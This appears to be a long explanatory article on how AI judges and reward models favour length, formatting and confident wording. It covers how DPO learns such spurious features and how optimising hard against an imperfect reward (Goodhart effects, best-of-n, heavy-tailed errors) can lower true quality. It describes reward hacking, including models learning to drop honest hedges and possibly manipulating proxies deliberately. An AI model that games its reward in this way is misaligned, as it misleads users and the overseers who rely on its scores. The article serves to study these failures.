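GPT-4 rated a long answer with several minor errors 110 points above a short correct one, and Claude-1 rated it 130 points above. Both AI judges also rated answers with major factual errors above answers with bad grammar. The major errors were obvious. For example, one answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

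Crowd workers barely distinguished between the answers. Their ratings imply that a correct answer would beat one with major errors only 59% of the time. Only the experts rated ungrammatical but correct answers well above answers with major errors, although their sample was small.

GPT-4 had detected many of the errors. When Wu and Aji had it rate accuracy alone, short correct answers (1158) scored well above long ones with several minor errors (993). The problem was mostly that its overall verdict gave the errors too little weight. This was partly because the prompt listed level of detail among the qualities to assess, and a 50-word answer usually has less detail.

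Feuer and colleagues found a similar imbalance on Arena-Hard-Auto. They altered every answer from one high-scoring model and measured how much the model's score fell. GPT-4o-mini was the judge and also did most of the rewriting, with instructions not to change or remove any factual claim.

- Making the answers sarcastic cost the model 96% of its score.
- Compressing them as far as possible cost 63%.
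- Changing one important fact in each answer, which the researchers did by hand, cost 13%.
- Making the wording repetitive and bland cost 8%.

Sarcasm affects every sentence of an answer, while the factual change affects only one, and few people would want a sarcastic assistant. But the researchers deliberately changed an important fact, for example by turning a claim that something always holds into a claim that it never does. If the user wanted to know that fact, the change made the answer useless, and 13% is a very small penalty for that.

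The same study reports that, across models, a judge's style ratings had a correlation of 0.999 with its overall verdicts, compared with 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the same judge gave both ratings, so a good overall impression could have raised the style rating just as easily as good style could have raised the verdict. The rewriting experiment is more informative because the researchers controlled what changed.

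### Do judged wins go with better knowledge and safety?

If judges mostly rewarded content, the models they favour should also do well on tests with answer keys. Feuer and colleagues compared rankings of eight leading models. The rankings from LiveBench and HELM, two collections of such tests, correlated at 0.94 with each other, but only at 0.51 and 0.40 with the ranking from Arena-Hard-Auto, which uses an AI judge. The abstract describes this as no correlation, which goes too far, because with eight models these figures are compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one.

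The researchers also built SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They used it to test three models before and after DPO on the same preference dataset. In the model whose judged score rose most, from 18.0 to 40.8, world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8 and safety rose from 43.9 to 48.9. Its instruction following rose by 1.9 points, less than the margin of error. In the other two models, the judged score rose by 8.1 and 4.6 points, knowledge also fell, and safety rose by less than a point.

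A large gain in the judge's scores therefore doesn't imply a comparable gain in knowledge or in following instructions. It could still reflect improvements that SOS-Bench doesn't measure, such as clearer explanations or better advice. Tests with answer keys are a poor way to measure whether an open-ended answer, such as a letter to a brother, has improved.

### Human raters reward length too

An AI judge that shares people's surface preferences will agree with them partly for that reason. Chatbot Arena users, for instance, picked the longer answer well over half the time in Chang and colleagues' sample. This weakens a defense developers often give for an AI judge, that it agrees with people. Arena-Hard-Auto, for example, had a correlation of 0.81 with human votes on Chatbot Arena in Feuer and colleagues' comparison.

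In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examine what people reward in more detail, using PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people talked with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the person rated every answer from 1 to 100. The researchers compared answers to the same prompt and adjusted for which model wrote them, where they appeared on the screen and 11 other features of the text.

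An increase of one standard deviation in answer length was associated with ratings 5.56 points higher. This was the strongest association of any feature, ahead of similarity in meaning to the prompt (3.69 points). Lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.93 points higher, and phrases typical of refusals with ratings 2.14 points lower. For comparison, the typical gap between a person's highest and lowest rating in one conversation was 52 points.

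Nobody varied length while holding content fixed, so these figures do not show that people were wrong to prefer longer answers. The figure for length fell from 5.56 to 1.84 later in the conversations, when people compared two answers from the same model. Part of the higher figure may therefore come from other differences between models that tend to go with length, although later turns may differ from opening ones in other ways.

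The participants' comments suggest that their preference for longer answers was partly genuine. The median answer had only 57 words. About 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% asked for shorter ones. Both figures are probably too low because the automatic coding missed many indirect requests. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations also gave length less weight in their ratings. However, participants tended to perceive longer answers as more factual, even though length does not make an answer true.

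Human raters don't always favour length. In Li and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 gave its highest grades to very long answers, which human graders marked down. People may prefer longer answers only up to a point, so a judge that learned from short answers that longer is better could badly misjudge long ones.

People also disagree with one another more than AI judges do, especially on open-ended prompts. Wu and Aji measured a Cohen's kappa of 0.51 between GPT-4 and Claude-1 but only 0.08 between crowd workers and experts, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judges' agreement doesn't show that they were accurate, since both preferred long answers with minor errors to short correct ones.

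### Self-preference

A judge may also favour answers from its own model or model family, which researchers call self-preference. This is easy to confuse with a real difference in quality. If a Claude judge picks Claude's answer over Gemini's 65% of the time, Claude's answers may simply be better. To find out, a researcher needs an independent estimate of quality, such as how often people or judges from other families pick Claude's answers in the same pairs. If they do so 62% of the time, self-preference could account for only the remaining 3 percentage points.

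Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 answer the same 50 questions with matching instructions about depth and style. The judges' preferences varied and did not consistently favour answers from their own model family. Soumik acknowledges that a judge may have preferred an answer because it was more accurate or complete, since the models wrote their answers independently. Soumik also cites a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues in which more capable judges did not reliably show less self-preference.

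Some self-preference could come from favouring a familiar format. If a model tends to write with headings and also rewards headings as a judge, it will favour its own answers even if it can't identify them as its own. Rewriting both answers in the same format before judging would help separate the effect of format from that of self-recognition.

### How judges have changed since 2023

The clearest improvement in AI judges is that the order of the answers affects them less, but it still changes a fair number of verdicts when the answers differ. GPT-4 and Claude-1 leaned towards the first answer in Wu and Aji's experiment, while Soumik's judges had position-bias scores of at most 0.04. Soumik's test used two identical answers, though, which makes a tie the obvious verdict. On 400 ordinary comparisons, requiring the same verdict in both orders raised the share of ties from 4% to 21% for GPT-4o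 and from 3% to 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Judges now vary more in whether they prefer longer answers. All of Wu and Aji's judges, human and AI, favoured longer answers, GPT-4 most strongly. By 2025, two of Soumik's five judges did not reward padding.

Newer models showed no such improvement on formatting. GPT-4o, the oldest of the five, had by far the weakest preference for Markdown, while the newer Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 models had the strongest. A larger model isn't necessarily a better judge either. When Ji and colleagues gave judges no background literature, Qwen3.5-27B had a lower Style Bias Index than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B (0.308 against 0.780), but it scored the stronger idea higher only 51% of the time, compared with 86% for the smaller model.

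None of these studies measured the style bias of a closed frontier model released in 2026. Such models may well be better at spotting errors, but the results from 2025 are a reason not to assume that they also give less weight to headings.

### When is form a real merit?

Form can make an answer better, so a preference for a certain form is a bias only to the extent that the form doesn't help the reader. Someone resetting a router will follow numbered steps more easily than a dense paragraph, and a longer answer may include the warning that prevents a mistake. But headings and bullet points would make a letter to a brother read like an office memo.

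Judges seem to take some account of this. In Soumik's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Markdown version of every mathematics answer, but their bias scores for creative writing were only 0.25 and 0.00. GPT-4o preferred prose for creative writing, with a score of −0.45. Each figure rests on only ten questions, but the results suggest that a bias score averaged over all subjects overstates the bias toward Markdown in stories and letters, and that some of the preference for Markdown on technical questions may be justified.

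An experiment that fixes the content and varies the form can show that form changes the verdict, but not that the change is a mistake. In Ji and colleagues' results, style affected clarity scores most, by 1.185 points on average. Clarity depends largely on how someone presents an idea, so a judge is right to give a rambling version a lower clarity score. The average effect of 0.702 points on feasibility is harder to defend, because confident wording does not make an experiment easier to run.

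Soumik and a volunteer each looked at 30 of the formatting pairs, without knowing which side would be Markdown, and chose the version they would rather read and use. They picked Markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five AI judges picked it 73% to 97% of the time. This suggests that the judges favor Markdown more than any benefit to readers would justify. But with only 60 verdicts, the margin of error is at least 12 percentage points, and the two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Human preferences are also an imperfect test for surface bias, since people may share it.

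Planted errors give firmer evidence because the flaw doesn't depend on taste. Replacing "always" with "never" is wrong whatever layout a reader prefers. Soumik similarly tests length by pairing padded answers with truncated ones, which separates extra words that carry information from extra words that don't. Both designs work best when researchers can say exactly what is missing or false. That is harder with two letters to a brother, which may differ only in warmth, emphasis and tact, since these are partly matters of form.

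The most direct test of answers like these would measure their effect on the reader. Researchers could randomly give people one of two versions of the same advice, then check what they understood, what they wrote and how the recipient reacted to it. These studies instead measured only what judges and raters preferred when they read the answers, which is all that a preference label records.

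## How do surface preferences in the rankings enter the trained model?

The loss rewards every feature that distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones, so if the rankings favor longer answers, the trained model can learn to favor them too. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) derives how this happens in DPO, using a simplified model that can be solved with algebra.

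### One margin, two kinds of feature

Suppose we describe each answer by a list of numbers, called its features. Core features are those that the answer's quality depends on. For the letter to the brother, they might include how early the refusal comes and whether the reason is honest. Surface features include the number of words or headings. Moya and colleagues call the two kinds causal and spurious. In the simplified model, the logarithm of an answer's probability is a weighted sum of its features, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

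DPO's loss depends on the margin *m*, which is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. The prompt-only terms cancel, which leaves

$$m = w_c \cdot \Delta_c + w_s \cdot \Delta_s, \qquad \text{loss} = -\ln \sigma(m)$$

Here Δ_c and Δ_s are the differences in core and surface features between the chosen and the rejected answer. The weights *w_c* and *w_s* are β times the change in the model's own weights since training began. Minimising this loss over *w_c* and *w_s* is ordinary logistic regression. A reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features gives the same equation, so the argument applies to reward models too.

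The loss depends only on the total, so extra headings can lower it just as better advice can. If a pair contains the same advice in two layouts, Δ_c is zero, and training can lower the loss only by giving layout some weight.

### How much content can length outvote?

Suppose raters compare many pairs of letters with equally good content, and the longer letter wins 70% of the time. Let Δ_s be 1 when the chosen letter is the longer one and −1 when it is the shorter one. The average loss is then

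$$-0.7 \ln \sigma(w_s) - 0.3 \ln \sigma(-w_s)$$

It is lowest when σ(*w_s*) equals 0.7, so the fitted weight on "longer" is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

We can compare this weight with the value of better content. If a letter with better advice would beat a worse letter of the same length 65% of the time, its content advantage is worth ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62. If the worse letter is longer, it gains 0.85 for length and loses 0.62 for content, so it comes out 0.23 ahead, and the model predicts that it will win 56% of comparisons. The length advantage outweighs any content advantage that would win less than 70% of comparisons between letters of equal length.

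A large difference in content can still outweigh the preference for length. Advice good enough to win 90% of comparisons at equal length adds 2.20 to the log-odds of winning, so a shorter letter that contains it would still win 79% of the time against a longer letter without it. But several answers from one capable model to the same prompt are often close in quality, and then the 0.85 weight on length will often decide the ranking.

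DPO can turn a moderate preference into a much larger change in what the model writes. Suppose raters prefer the longer of two letters 70% of the time. Fitting that preference completely requires a margin of about 0.85. The margin equals β times the change in the log-odds of the two letters, so with β at 0.1, the log-odds must change by about 8.5. If the two letters were equally likely before training, the model would then write the longer one about 4,800 times as often as the shorter one. Real training runs usually stop well short of a complete fit, and a network can't adjust each answer separately, but the raters' 70% still doesn't predict how often the trained model will choose the longer form.

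### Two sources of surface weight

Real pairs differ in content and form at once, so training has to estimate both weights together. Moya and colleagues solve for them by replacing the logistic curve with a straight line, which is accurate to within 0.02 for margins between −1 and 1. With one core feature (content) and one surface feature (length), both scaled so that their squared differences average 1, the solution reduces to

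$$w_s = \frac{2(\mu_s - \rho\,\mu_c)}{1-\rho^2}, \qquad w_c = \frac{2(\mu_c - \rho\,\mu_s)}{1-\rho^2}$$

The term μ_c is the average amount by which the chosen answers exceed the rejected ones in content, and μ_s is the same average for length. The term ρ measures how strongly differences in content and length go together across the pairs, whichever answer won.

The first source of reliance is μ_s, a surface difference that predicts the winner directly. Raters who like long answers produce it, but so can the way developers build the pairs. In the Olmo 3 data, the chosen answer always came from a much larger model than the rejected one, so any layout habit specific to the larger model predicts the winner even if no rater preferred it. This difference affects training from the first step, when every pair has a margin of zero and the update to each weight is proportional to the chosen answers'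 average lead in the corresponding feature.

The other source is ρ, which Moya and colleagues call correlation leakage. A letter that covers more of what the brother might ask is usually longer, so its length partly indicates how much it covers. Kobalczyk (2025) notes that the underlying features of texts often correlate strongly, which makes it hard for a learned reward to generalise to answers where the correlation doesn't hold.

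The two sources interact, as the table shows for pairs in which the chosen answers lead by 0.2 in content and ρ is 0.5.

| Chosen answers' average lead in length | Fitted weight on content | Fitted weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.27 | +0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.53 | −0.27 |

With these numbers, better content alone would make the chosen answers longer by 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. If the difference is larger than that, the model learns to reward length. If chosen and rejected answers have the same average length, the model learns to penalise length, because the better content would normally have made the chosen answers longer. Balancing the average lengths in a dataset therefore doesn't guarantee a model that is neutral about length.

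Moya and colleagues prove that either source generally produces a nonzero surface weight unless the two terms cancel. This exception is mathematically narrow, but it includes the important case where raters judge content alone and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The difference in length between chosen and rejected answers is then exactly what their content predicts, and logistic regression recovers the raters' weights, including the zero on length. A correlation between quality and length alone therefore doesn't corrupt the model if the labels meet these conditions and the model can measure content accurately.

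In practice, neither condition is likely to hold. Human raters and AI judges both reward some surface features directly, and a model's measure of content is noisy. If noise makes up half the variance in that measure, the weight on length in the middle row of the table rises from 0 to 0.11, because length now adds information that the noisy measure has lost. A short training run can also leave some weight on surface features. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, the raters judged only core features, yet the surface weights overshot before gradually falling as training continued.

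### Why more data from the same source doesn't help

The quantities μ and ρ are averages over the process that produced and labelled the pairs, so collecting more pairs from that process only makes their estimates more precise. With pairs of equal content, the weight on "longer" in the 70% example would come out at 0.85 with either 1,000 or 100,000 pairs. Only the margin of error would shrink, from about 0.14 to about 0.01.

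Moya and colleagues split a trained model's shortfall in use into two parts. The first comes from the finite sample and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs. The second is the gap between the best weights for the training data and the best weights for the answers the model is later used on, and more training data from the same distribution doesn't close it.

A weight on length may improve the reward model's predictions as long as length goes with quality just as it did when the reward model was trained. The weight does harm when that relationship weakens or reverses. Training a model against the reward can itself cause this change, because the model can learn to write longer letters without putting more advice in them.

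Two of the paper's experiments test this on neural networks. In the first, core and surface features both depended on a hidden quality score, and a random network mixed them so that the trained model's inputs did not show which features were which. After training, the model's accuracy was about 70 percentage points higher on pairs where the surface features agreed with quality than on pairs where they conflicted. When the researchers reversed the correlation, the model picked the better option only about 25% of the time, and more training data of the same kind did not raise this figure.

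The second experiment used a language model (Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, according to the researchers' summary, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*) to recommend one of two hotels based on their descriptions. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as lobby size and number of employees were merely correlated with quality in the training data. After ordinary DPO, the model chose correctly 92% of the time on similar data, 74% when the researchers suppressed the correlation and 64% when they reversed it. The last figure is still above chance, so the model had also learned something about price, distance and rating.

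The researchers built the correlation into the data and knew the correct choice, which made the effect easier to show. They have not yet tested the account on ordinary preference data, where nobody has separated the two kinds of feature. As a remedy, they propose adding pairs of equal quality with randomly assigned labels, which works by changing the distribution.

### Length and layout in trained reward models

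Ordinary preference data contain the imbalance that the theory requires. In open preference datasets, the longer answer is chosen 56% to 63% of the time, according to 2024 work cited in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026). Some of those longer answers will have won because they were better, so these percentages are not comparable with the 70% in the example, which holds content equal. In the same 2024 work, reward models trained on such data amplified this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and reward.

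Wang, Donoway and Murfet also trained a reward model of their own, starting from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, on a popular preference dataset. They tested it on RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers and has a language model rewrite them in plainer styles. Each answer appears in a short version, a detailed plain-text version and a detailed version with Markdown. The reward model's accuracy was

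- 87.6% when the correct answer had the more elaborate style,
- 70.6% when both answers had the same style,
- 42.4% when the incorrect answer had the more elaborate style.

In the last case, accuracy was worse than chance. The pattern also resembles the effect of a fixed bonus for style. On the log-odds scale used for the weights above, a favourable style raises accuracy by about 1.1 and an unfavourable one lowers it by about 1.2. This is only a rough check, because accuracy over many pairs isn't the same as the predicted probability for one pair.

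### Training on the first part of each answer

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) kept only the opening of both answers in every training pair, trained reward models from a small Gemma model on these shortened pairs, and measured their accuracy on RewardBench. Cutting off most of each answer should make the training data much less useful if the difference between chosen and rejected answers lies mainly in their full content.

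With one dataset of 80,000 pairs, training on full answers gave 75.9% accuracy. Training on the first 40% of each answer gave 76.4%, and training on a quarter still gave 69.9%. With another dataset, accuracy rose from 66.0% on full answers to 72.2% on only the first half. The researchers report a similar result for DPO with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-4o judged models trained on half of each answer or less to be about as good as models trained on full answers, or better.

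In the loan example, a cut at 40% would probably remove answer A's suggestion to close the letter with something unrelated to money. It would keep answer B's sympathetic opening and first heading. If reward models can learn as much from truncated answers as from full ones, they may be learning little from the later advice.

But a signal that appears early in an answer can reflect its substance. Qi and colleagues give the example of two answers to whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger, one of which is right in its first sentence and the other wrong. The opening also predicts the quality of the rest, since a writer who misunderstands the question at the start seldom recovers. And because the researchers cut every answer by the same proportion, the longer answer stayed longer, so a model could still learn to favour length. The experiment shows that the labels can largely be predicted from the openings,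 but not whether this is due to tone and layout or to a correct first sentence. Qi and colleagues warn that training on truncated answers may improve benchmark scores while moving the model further from what people value.

### Biases that persist in current reward models

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some now curate their preference data to remove it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) checked how well this has worked by testing five reward models, including the RewardBench 2 leader at the time and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

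The length test used school mathematics problems, where an answer can be made longer without becoming less correct. Each problem had a concise correct answer of about 170 words, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a padded correct answer of about 480 words. A reward model with no length bias would score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer was concise or padded, but none of the five models did. The older model favoured padded answers and could barely distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones at their normal lengths. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise incorrect answer above a padded correct one.

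Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to data curated against verbosity. The last row of the table above suggests how such curation could cause it. If curators equalise the lengths of chosen and rejected answers while better answers still tend to be longer, the fitted weight on length becomes negative. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models, and curators may instead have removed too many pairs in which the longer answer won.

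All five models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. The researchers began some answers with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the answer was wrong, every model scored the confident version higher, although the hedged one is less misleading. When they hedged the correct answer, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. A language model trained with such a reward could learn to drop its hedges whether or not its answers were correct.

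The team also found biases towards agreeing with the user, towards answers in certain positions, and for or against the writing styles of particular language models. Most of the tests used questions with known answers, which made the errors easy to identify. Letters and stories have no correct answer to offset the effect of surface features on a reward model's score, so the biases could well matter more there, but this study did not measure that.

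### Where the linear account breaks down

The formulas for the two sources assume that margins are small. In Moya and colleagues' simulations, the straight-line approximation underestimated the surface weights once margins grew well past 1, and correcting for the curve made the predictions accurate again. Large margins therefore affect how well the approximation predicts the size of the weights, but the mechanism still holds.

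A more serious limitation is that the simplified model has fixed features and gives each feature one weight for all prompts. A neural network learns its own features during training and can combine them. It could learn to reward headings in instructions but not in letters, which a single weight on headings can't express. It could also learn a bias that depends on several properties at once, such as rewarding confident agreement only when the user has stated an opinion.

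Fein and colleagues found some evidence of both simple and complicated biases. They looked for a single direction in a reward model's internal activations that separated, for example, padded answers from concise ones, and then removed it. This substantially reduced the biases for length, uncertainty and position without much loss of accuracy, so a linear description captures a good part of them. The same method was less effective against the bias towards agreeing with users and the sensitivity to particular models' styles. They suggest that these biases are entangled with signs of real quality and with one another, so removing one direction may only redirect the bias.

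A correlation in the data also doesn't always damage the trained model. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted shortcuts of varying strength in synthetic tasks and compared three training methods. Stronger shortcuts often, but not always, made the models worse, and DPO was relatively robust on mathematical reasoning. This fits the linear account if the model already measures the core feature well, but the account can't predict on which tasks it will.

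Researchers have to estimate the weight a neural network gives to surface features from its behaviour, because they can't read it directly from the network. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) change an answer's surface features while keeping its core features approximately fixed, and measure how much the implicit reward changes. This is straightforward for a hotel's lobby size, but a letter's warmth is partly form and partly content, so the size of the measured bias will depend on how the researchers classify warmth.

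## What happens when a model is optimised hard against an imperfect score?

The score keeps rising, but the quality it stands for rises more slowly and may eventually fall. This is an example of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A developer can't use the law to predict how much quality to expect or when quality will start to fall, because both depend on the errors in the score. Best-of-n selection is the simplest setting for working them out.

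### The best of 16 letters

Suppose a model writes 16 letters to the brother and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Let *V* be a letter's true quality and *X* the part of the score that comes from surface features, so the proxy is *U* = *V* + *X*. Assume *V* and *X* are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1).

The variances add, so *U* has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the winning letter's proxy score averages 1.77 × 1.41, or 2.5. Quality and surface contribute equally to the variance of the score, so each accounts for half of that gain. Quality rises by 1.25, half of what the score suggests. In general,

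$$\text{gain in quality} = m_n \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(V,U)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(U)}}$$

where *m_n* is the average maximum of *n* standard normal draws.

Selection also moves the distribution of answers away from the starting model's. Rank every letter the model might write by its score, and let *v* be a letter's position from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). Ordinary sampling makes every position equally likely, while the best of *n* has density *nv*ⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence between the two is

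$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n v^{n-1} \ln\!\big(n v^{n-1}\big)\,dv = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For *n* = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats (the unit for KL with natural logarithms). *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares this formula with the true divergence, which is lower if the model tends to give the same answer repeatedly, because choosing among identical answers changes nothing.

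Now suppose the surface term has twice the standard deviation of quality and a correlation of −0.75 with it, as it might if the letters with the most headings and padding tended to contain the worst advice. The variance of the score is again 2 (1 + 4 − 3), but its covariance with quality is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The same selection raises the score by 2.5 at the same KL divergence of 1.84, so a developer who sees only the scores cannot distinguish this case from the previous one, even though quality now falls by about 0.6.

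When the surface term is twice as spread out as quality, selection does harm once the correlation between the two drops below −0.5. Selection can't do harm in this model, whatever the correlation, if the surface term varies no more than quality does. Sixteen letters from one capable model may well differ more in layout than in the value of their advice, so the harmful case is plausible.

### How a good proxy can fail later

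In the harmful case above, the proxy's correlation with quality was −0.35 before any selection, so rating a random sample of letters would have revealed the problem. A proxy that works on ordinary answers but fails on extreme ones is harder to detect.

Suppose the proxy is a letter's length *L*, measured in standard deviations from the average, and quality is *L* − *L*²/4. Quality then rises with length until a letter is two standard deviations longer than average, and falls after that. Among ordinary letters, length and quality have a correlation of 0.94, which would look excellent in a validation test.

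| Letters to choose from | KL divergence | Average length of winner | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 1.14 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 0.37 |

Length rises steadily down the table, while quality peaks somewhere between 16 and 100 letters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a similar example about length to explain extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes answers outside the range where the proxy was reliable. The loss in the independent case, where selection is partly based on noise, is called regressional Goodhart. It makes the score too optimistic but does not by itself lower quality.

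### Heavy-tailed errors

Rare but enormous errors can completely eliminate the relationship between score and quality. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function. Formally, e^{tx}·P(*X* > *x*) goes to infinity as *x* grows, for every positive *t*. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with heavy-tailed errors a model can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model. Suppose that errors larger than *t* occur with probability 1/*t*². The starting model then produces an answer with an error above 10,000 once in 100 million tries. If training raises that to once in 1,000, the average score rises by at least 10. The KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.01, and average quality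 barely changes, because the other 999 answers come from practically the same distribution as before. If the model instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 tries, it gains the same 10 points with a divergence of about 0.00015.

This isn't possible when errors are normally distributed. An error of 10 standard deviations is then so rare that producing one in a tenth of all answers requires a KL divergence of about 5. Doing so raises the average score by only one point.

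Selecting answers by score has the same weakness. If the score's error is sufficiently heavy-tailed compared with quality, a very high score nearly always comes from one huge error, and the average quality of the selected answers falls back to that of unselected ones. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, quality keeps rising as the KL penalty weakens, without limit if quality is unbounded.

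Under hard optimisation, quality can fall back to its starting level or below it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful, and prove that the tail of the error decides which applies. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that error and quality are independent. They conclude that when both have light tails, dependence does not change the nature of the effect. This need not contradict the −0.75 example, where the proxy was already a bad measure before optimisation.

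Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, give heavy-tailed scores. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. The team also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one they found in 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of 13.35, because the sequence is so improbable, and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but the study covered only two fairly small models, whose errors were probably not independent of quality.

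Scores with a fixed range, such as ROUGE, BLEU or a judge's rating from 1 to 10, cannot have heavy tails in this sense. This rules out only the catastrophic case. These scores can still be over-optimised, and ROUGE is among the earliest examples with large language models.

### Optimising summaries for ROUGE

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts from human comparisons that SAGE later used to test similarity metrics. To compare ROUGE with their reward models as optimisation targets, they sampled summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model, kept the one with the highest score, and asked people whether they preferred it to a human-written reference. They varied the number of samples, up to 2,048 per post.

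Summaries chosen by ROUGE stopped improving sooner than those chosen by the reward models, and at a substantially lower rate of human preference. ROUGE also became less informative as the models improved. It agreed with human raters about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained only to imitate references, but only about 50%, no better than chance, on summaries from a model trained with human feedback. This is compatible with BLEU being a workable reward for base models, since a metric can help a weak model and stop being informative as the model improves.

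The learned reward models were better targets, but they also failed under strong optimisation. The researchers trained a series of models against an early version of their reward model, using progressively weaker KL penalties, and had people judge the summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse while the predicted preference kept rising. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

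### Gold and proxy reward models

Tracing such a curve precisely takes a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded the gold score at each stage.

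They measured the amount of optimisation as *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. With the starting model's average gold score set to 0, the gold score *R* followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The first curve is for best-of-n and the second is for reinforcement learning. In each, α sets how steeply quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's failures reduce the gain. (This β is not the weight of the KL penalty, which is also written β.) Both constants depend on the proxy and the method.

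The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = α/2β with a gain of α²/4β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be a gain of 1.25 at *d* = 2.5, which means choosing among roughly 1,400 answers. The gain would fall to zero at *d* = 5, but getting there would take more than 100 billion answers. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at *d* = e^{α/β − 1}, but it is inaccurate close to the starting model, where its slope becomes infinite.

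The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt. It still predicted the gold score well when they tested it with up to 60,000.

- Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality peaked higher.
- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more data helped.
- A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.
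- Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so a KL limit found for one method does not carry over to the other.

The main limitation is that the gold score also came from a model. If the gold model scored answers with headings higher, adding headings would count as an increase in quality. The experiment measures how a proxy departs from its labels, but not how the labels depart from what people need, which is the source of most of the surface preferences described so far. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also warn that their curves may stop holding once models are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, which the GPT-3 models they used were not.

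DPO can be over-optimised even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score and found that DPO and similar methods follow the same curve as reinforcement learning. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate, but it did not remove the decline in win rate and may have made it worse.

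### How much optimisation can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. In their simplified model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction *p* of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K*, the gain in quality is at most

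$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The two terms in the minimum are separate upper limits, one set by the KL divergence and the other by the data. Shifting the mean of a normal distribution by *g* standard deviations gives a KL divergence of *g*²/2, so a limit of *K* on the divergence allows a shift of at most √(2*K*) standard deviations. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to the prompt, and the best of *N* normal draws lies only about √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations above the mean. The data contain no information about which of the remaining answers are good.

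The KL budget should therefore grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 more nats. Optimising beyond the budget gains nothing and, with an imperfect proxy, may make the answers worse. The rule gives how fast the budget should grow but not how large it should be, because nobody knows *p* for real prompts.

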